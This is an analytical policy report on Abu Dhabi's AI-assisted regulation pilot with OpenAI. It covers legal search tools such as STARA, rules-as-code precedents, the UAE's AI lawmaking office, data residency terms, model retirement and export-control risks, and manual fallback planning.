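- It attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references that a reader would need. One section of San Francisco's code defines terms for a whole chapter, so the software copies those definitions to each passage in the chapter that uses them.
- A broad keyword filter reduces the collection to several thousand passages.
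- A language model compares each remaining passage with the user's description and gives reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, which is now well behind the best models. They compared the results with lists that people had compiled and checked a random sample of 50 results from each search by hand.

| Search | On the earlier list | Share of those that STARA found | New finds | Correct in the sample |
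|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of federal law requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 99.5% | 5,365 | 96% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 99.8% | 514 | 98% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 100% | 33 | 94% |

The new finds are impressive, but the percentages are less certain than they look. In a sample of 50, a score of 94% means 47 correct results, and the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 98%. The third column counts only provisions that people had already found, which were probably easier to find. People and STARA both rely on keywords, so both may miss a provision with unusual wording.

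*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reported lower scores on a harder test, which asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. The expected answers came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling. STARA agreed with the survey on 83% of the questions, compared with 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw's tool. Some of the disagreements occurred because the lawyers had missed some laws. For example, the survey listed ten states with laws on helping unemployed people start businesses, and STARA found nine of those and five more.

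After such corrections, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. The researchers, who include some of STARA's developers, made these corrections only for STARA, so the 92% can't be compared with the other tools' scores. Its remaining errors included misreading exceptions and confusing related legal concepts, and a search for conflicts depends heavily on interpreting both correctly.

#### What the city did with the results

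San Francisco's city attorney used STARA to search for every report that local law requires a city department to write. The municipal code and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words. STARA found 528 reporting requirements, up from roughly 177 in 2000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). None of the published accuracy tests covers this search, so the number of requirements it missed is unknown.

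The city could amend 488 of the 528 by ordinance. After consulting the departments, the city attorney proposed deleting 140 of these, modifying 34 and leaving the other 314 unchanged. One of the proposed deletions was a report due every two years on newspaper racks, which the city had already removed from its streets.

Other choices were political. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported in June that Supervisor Myrna Melgar supported most of the changes but asked whether the city still needed to track "whether women are being paid the same as men". Some supervisors objected to putting so much into a single vote, and others were concerned about changes to surveillance reports. The Board of Supervisors passed the 362-page ordinance 7 to 4 in July (Mission Local, 2026).

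The city consulted the departments that write the reports, and one sign that a report was obsolete was that nobody produced it any more. That test is reasonable for a report on newspaper racks, but many reports exist so that outsiders can monitor a department, which could stop writing one to avoid scrutiny and then call it obsolete. A search tool can't distinguish an outdated duty from a neglected one. If DGE does something similar, it should also consult the people who read the reports.

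Tools like STARA could also help with conflicts between levels of government. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, a separate policy brief by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), mentions a San Francisco rule that people working on public works contracts must be citizens, which probably violates federal law. Once someone has found the rule, they don't need a solver to see the problem. Abu Dhabi can't simply borrow STARA, though, because Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only American law among the collections STARA covers, and access is limited to a closed trial.

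### Testing a change before making it

To test a proposed rule, an agency can run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at the ones where the result changes. Suppose ADAFSA wants to raise the minimum shelf life in the invented article 12 from half to two-thirds, and has records of 1,000 chilled shipments for local sale. On arrival, 30 had less than half of their shelf life left, and 120 had between half and two-thirds. The current rule refuses 30 shipments, and the new one would refuse 150. Officials could then examine the extra 120 and might find that most are cheese from distant countries, which nobody had meant to keep out.

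The test is useful, but it doesn't predict how importers would respond. Some would switch to faster ships or air freight, and others would stop importing those cheeses. The test also counts only the refusals and doesn't estimate how much food would stay fresh for longer in people's fridges, which was presumably the reason for the change.

Records are much less useful for testing a looser rule. If ADAFSA lowered the minimum to a third, some of the 30 shipments it had refused would now pass, but its files would not include the shipments that importers never sent because they knew the old limit. The agency would have to invent plausible shipments and guess how many importers would send.

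#### OpenFisca in France

Tax and benefit rules suit this method best, because they are mostly arithmetic and governments hold good data on incomes. OpenFisca, the software New South Wales later used for its gaming regulation, began inside the French government in 2011 and contains much of France's tax and benefit law as code. A user can change a tax rate, recalculate taxes and benefits for every household in a sample, and add up the gains and losses.

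The French state used the same code in two ways. A public website, Mes Aides, asked people about their circumstances and estimated which benefits they could claim. In 2019 the National Assembly released LexImpact, which lets members of parliament change the income tax rules and see the effect on typical households. Opposition members could test an amendment without asking the finance ministry for figures. This is the nearest precedent for Abu Dhabi's plan to use one set of rules both for individual cases and for testing changes, although Mes Aides did not decide claims.

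The agencies that pay France's benefits kept their own software, and in 2020 the government closed Mes Aides in favour of another official portal. Volunteers kept a version of Mes Aides running.

#### Better Rules in New Zealand

New Zealand's Better Rules project tried to fix the problem earlier, while officials were still designing the rules. In a three-week trial in 2018, policy staff, legal drafters and programmers worked as one team on two existing laws, one on rebates for local property taxes and one on holiday pay. They mapped the concepts, drew the decisions as diagrams, then wrote both prose and code from those diagrams.

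The team concluded that laws are hard to turn into code unless they were written with that in mind. Working together also exposed gaps and ambiguities while they were still easy to fix. The team's main achievement was a method that influenced later work in New South Wales and elsewhere. But the team spent only three weeks on two laws, which is too little to show that the method works for a whole government, and New Zealand's government hasn't adopted it as the normal way to make law.

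#### Why these projects rarely spread

A department that encodes its rules has to pay experts and keep the code up to date, while most of the benefit goes to applicants, software companies and other departments. It usually has working software already, which is risky to replace. Small innovation teams run many of the trials on temporary funding, so the code loses its maintainers when the funding ends. The methods also work much better for calculations than for rules that depend on judgement, which limits their use even when there is plenty of money.

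Abu Dhabi is better equipped to handle some of these problems than France or New Zealand were. DGE has a large budget and can require departments to take part, and language models have made the code much cheaper to draft. Maintenance is the weaker point because the digital strategy that funds MRG ends in 2027, but someone will have to update the encoded rules for as long as officials rely on them.

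### The federal Regulatory Intelligence Office

The UAE's federal government has gone further and plans to use AI to write laws as well as test them. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) reports that on 14 April 2025 the federal Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence" system and created the Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead the use of AI in drafting and updating legislation.

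Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* reports that officials project the system will speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. They haven't published how long a law took before or which steps would get faster. AI can greatly shorten legal research and drafting, but if consultation and negotiation between ministries take most of the time, saving 70% would require cutting those too.

The main public result since then is the white paper presented at Davos in January 2026. Middle East AI News names the Office's director, Asma Al Nabouda, as a co-author. According to Pinsent Masons, the white paper proposes a digital copy of the law that is supposed to reveal "gaps, conflicts and redundancies" and show how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. The paper also puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", which is a better aim than the 70% target but harder to measure. As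 of early December 2026, the coverage included no law that officials credited to the system and no measured time savings.

Nobody has announced a formal link between the Office and MRG, although G42 companies have worked on both the white paper and the pilot. Abu Dhabi's encoded rules would be an obvious source for the planned map of federal and local laws, and ADAFSA could use the map to see when one of its rules conflicts with a federal one. If the two teams choose different formats and definitions, somebody will have to translate between them.

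### Objections to AI in rulemaking

In the United States, the concern is mostly that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported that this concern is growing while the Trump administration is trying to remove many regulations. American courts can strike down a rule, or the repeal of one, if the agency's reasons are inadequate. An official who repeals a rule because a model recommended it may have no better reason to give.

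The usual reply, that AI only searches and drafts while people decide, gets weaker as the number of changes grows. San Francisco is a fairly good example of people deciding, because staff checked the results by hand and elected politicians argued about them in public. But while a supervisor can read the file on one reporting duty, most politicians won't study 174 changes in a 362-page ordinance. It would help to vote separately on any change that a member or an affected group disputes, and to pass undisputed ones, such as those on newspaper racks, together.

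The UAE's new decree-law on AI in federal bodies requires human review of AI-generated recommendations and procedures, as well as decisions about individual applicants, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). That presumably includes recommended amendments, but it isn't clear whether the public will learn which parts of a law came from an AI model.

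Faster lawmaking also makes it harder for people to keep up with the laws they have to obey. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects the rules for businesses to change more often under the federal plan. A large company can pay someone to track the changes, but a café owner may still be following last year's rules. Supporters can answer that outdated rules also do harm, and that machine-readable laws would let software alert the people affected by a change. Such alerts would require the government to publish the encoded rules.

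The choice of what to measure is a less discussed problem. The federal system would monitor each law against defined targets, and processing times and business registrations are easier to count than fairness or privacy. If the software recommends amendments that improve the numbers, the law will increasingly favour outcomes that are easy to count. Human reviewers can resist this only if they are free to reject an amendment that improves every number.

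## Where the models run and who controls the data

According to the official statement in Gulf News, MRG's "real-time model computation" takes place in data centres inside the UAE, on GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. OpenAI calls this inference residency. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and OpenAI offers to keep it within a region only in the United States, Europe and the UAE.

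CairoScene also reports that the computation follows local cybersecurity requirements, that the Abu Dhabi Government owns the data generated through the system, and that this data is not used to train AI models. The contract isn't public, so the best guide to its details is OpenAI's general promises to customers, though Abu Dhabi may have negotiated stricter terms.

### What stays in the UAE

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* covers the versions of ChatGPT for large organisations and universities. A custom system like MRG more probably uses the API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model. OpenAI has separate terms for that. Taken together, the two sets of terms come to roughly this:

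| Step or data | Location |
|---|---|
| The model's reading of a certificate, and its answer | UAE |
| Saved files and conversations, with their backups | UAE |
| Extracting the text from a PDF or Word file | Possibly abroad |
| Logins, routing of requests, usage statistics, logs without content | Possibly abroad |
| Billing and support requests | Possibly abroad |
| The blank form that the model has to fill in | Possibly abroad |

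Text extraction matters most for food imports. If an importer's health certificate arrives as a PDF, the ChatGPT terms allow a server in another country to extract the text and send it to the model in the UAE. The whole certificate would then have gone abroad, even though the model would run locally. ADAFSA could avoid this by extracting the text on the government's own computers. A blank form reveals much less, so field names such as "slaughter date" may leave the country, but the information entered in those fields shouldn't.

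OpenAI answers "No" to the question of whether all processing stays in the region, and refers customers who need more to a roadmap that it is still developing. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* nevertheless recommends the service to sectors that need assurance that data processing "never leaves the country".

The phrase "real-time" in the official statement may also limit what it covers. For the UAE, OpenAI's API terms list local processing for ordinary requests but only local storage for batches, which are large jobs that don't need an immediate answer. If ADAFSA reran thousands of old applications as a batch, the computation could happen abroad. OpenAI commits to decrypting incoming requests within the region for the United States and Europe, but not for the UAE.

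By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include API requests and answers for up to 30 days, so that it can look for abuse. Customers who want their data in the UAE need OpenAI's approval for a setting that keeps the content of requests out of the logs, plus a further approval for the UAE. Reading images, such as scanned certificates, requires an enhanced version of the setting. OpenAI can withdraw the setting for a particular model, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read requests that its software flags, which are unlikely to include food certificates.

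Where data is stored also depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, customers on that plan can store their content outside the United States, but OpenAI still keeps their safety and abuse-monitoring data in the United States.

### Who owns the data

The two reported terms on data are believable but not special concessions to Abu Dhabi, since any OpenAI business customer gets similar ones. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* describes such customers' data as "entirely owned by you", and since March 2023 OpenAI hasn't trained its models on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in.

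"Data generated through the system" presumably includes the assessments. It may not include the corrections officials make when they overrule an assessment, or the encoded rules, which engineers at OpenAI or Inception42 may have written. The rules are probably the most valuable part, since they take the most expert work and any replacement supplier would need them. It is also unclear whether the ban on training binds Inception42, which has developed its own language models.

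Importers have no say in these terms. Their invoices and certificates show who supplies them and how much they buy, and CairoScene mentions no limit on how other government bodies may use that information.

### The Microsoft and Core42 cloud

Abu Dhabi had arranged a place to keep government data before it launched MRG. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud company, to build a sovereign cloud for the whole government. The cloud combines Microsoft's Azure with Insight, a Core42 system for controlling where data goes and who can use it. It is meant to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day.

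Nobody has said how MRG connects to this cloud. The natural design would keep the applications, encoded rules and assessment records there, and send OpenAI's models only the text needed for each check. The government could then extract text from PDFs without sending the PDFs abroad. OpenAI also lets API customers use their own keys, including keys from Azure, to encrypt the content it stores for them, so DGE could cut off access to that content by withdrawing a key. But Azure also belongs to an American company, so Abu Dhabi would still depend on American suppliers.

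### Control of the model

OpenAI keeps the weights of its main GPT models to itself, even if the models run on GPUs in the UAE. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they make up most of a model. Without them, a customer can't copy the model, move it to other machines or keep it running after OpenAI turns it off. No public account suggests that MRG is an exception.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or order can make an American provider such as OpenAI hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. This is a good reason to let OpenAI store as little as possible.

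OpenAI decides which models UAE customers can run locally, and the list has changed quickly. In early June 2026 it offered only GPT-5.2 there, and this was still the case at the end of August. By October it had switched ChatGPT customers to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and by late November to the GPT-5.6 family. API customers could choose among GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. The newer GPT-6.1 models were available with data residency only in the United States and Europe.

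OpenAI also decides when to retire a model. It promises at least six months' notice for general models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But on 14 October 2026 it gave notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, only three months later, and its schedule lists no reason. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. A food regulation can easily stay in force for ten years, so ADAFSA should expect to change models several times under the same rule.

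Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date. Abu Dhabi is probably a large enough customer to ask for this, but nobody has announced such a request.

### When the model changes

Suppose ADAFSA keeps 1,000 past applications with known correct results, and the old and new models each get 990 right. If the two models fail on different applications, 20 applications get a different result. Ten of those changes are improvements, but in the other ten the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, although neither the rules nor the facts have changed. An importer who ships the same cheese every month could face a new objection and have no way to understand it.

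ADAFSA therefore has to compare results file by file, because two equal scores can hide these changes. It also needs to run the old model twice. If its two runs differ on five files, some of the 20 differences are probably ordinary variation. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching.

The amount of retesting depends on the design. If code applies the rules, a new model can change only the facts it extracts, and staff can compare those directly, such as two readings of the same expiry date. If the model judges each case, staff have to retest every rule, including those that rarely lead to a refusal.

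The government should keep the test cases on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its tool for running such tests, to close on 30 November 2026, four weeks after MRG's launch, and directed customers to a different product. A team with its only copy in Evals would have had to move it during the pilot.

### Export controls and attacks on data centres

The US government can also interrupt access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Having the GPUs in the UAE would not protect MRG from a similar order against OpenAI. It might increase the risk, because OpenAI has to put the weights themselves on machines outside the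 United States. The six months' notice wouldn't help either, because OpenAI makes an exception for compliance.

But the order affected one company's newest models for 19 days. It isn't evidence that Washington plans to cut off the UAE, whose AI campus American companies are helping to build. MRG probably also runs on older models, which seem less likely to be targeted.

The war with Iran has already interrupted cloud services in the UAE. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), published in The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, was also a potential target.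 Reuters' sources said the UAE was now likely to spread the rest of the campus over several sites and was considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

The redesign concerns future buildings and doesn't mean that MRG has stopped or moved. Two of Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue with extra protection. MRG may not depend on that phase. OpenAI was already offering local computation in June, but in September the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to come online. The service therefore probably started in other data centres, which OpenAI hasn't named.

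The damage to Amazon's data centres is more relevant, because it shows that an attack can disrupt services for six months. A cloud company can normally send requests to another country when a data centre fails, but inference residency, the promise to compute only in the UAE, rules that out. Under the ChatGPT terms, the backups are in the UAE as well. The government should decide in advance whether, in an emergency, it would rather send certificates abroad or do without the system. Sending them abroad seems acceptable for most food paperwork, but it would be much harder to justify for medical records if MRG later covers data access.

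### Ways to reduce the dependence

Relying on one leading supplier has advantages. ADAFSA has only one model to test, fewer companies see importers' documents, and it's clear whom to call when something breaks. OpenAI also has strong reasons to keep Abu Dhabi happy. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, mentions reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round for the company. A customer with that much influence might get longer notice or dedicated capacity, though the same ties would make it awkward to leave.

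UAE customers get OpenAI's newest models late, which weakens the argument from quality. Still, relying on one supplier seems reasonable for a pilot in which an outage would mostly slow approvals. It would be a worse choice once construction permits and business licences depended on the same system.

| Measure | Main benefit | Main weakness | Known to be in place for MRG? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and tests in an open format that the government owns | Makes it possible to change supplier | Needs another model or staff to take over | No. The format is unpublished |
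| Second supplier | Covers a withdrawal or price rise by OpenAI | The same export order or attack could affect both | No |
| Open-weight model | The government can keep one version indefinitely | The government has to run and secure it | No |
| Manual checking | Works without any model | Needs enough trained officials | Partly. Officials still decide, but no plan for an outage is public |

An open format is the cheapest of these and should come first. Rules written as executable code would also keep working during a model outage, because officials could type in the dates and certificate numbers themselves for the program to check. Indexed clauses would be much less useful without a model to apply them.

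Adding a second supplier would create more work for ADAFSA, which would have to test both models after every change to either and might have to explain why two importers with the same product got different results on the same day. DGE already buys AI from Microsoft and Inception42 for other work, but nobody has said that either could take over MRG. Microsoft's Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so it might not be a real alternative.

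Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can run the models. A government could keep using the same version until it chose to change. Companies other than OpenAI also sell computing for language models in the UAE. Telnyx's *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live* (2026) advertises processing on the company's own GPUs in Dubai. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, and using one could be politically difficult because, according to the Reuters report, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips. The Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and OpenAI's own open-weight gpt-oss models avoid that problem. They are probably weaker than the best GPT models but may be good enough to read a certificate.

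Manual checking is the only fallback ADAFSA has certainly used before, and it depends on keeping enough staff to do it. In the earlier hypothetical, reading 1,000 applications in full took 250 hours, while reading only the flagged files and a small sample took 29. If ADAFSA received 1,000 applications a week, it would need one full-time official with the system and six or seven without it. If it cut the team to one and then lost access to the model for 19 days, as Anthropic's customers did in June, about 2,700 applications would arrive and the official could read about 430 of them. To avoid that backlog, ADAFSA could train officials from its other teams to check imports by hand and have them practise for a day every few months.
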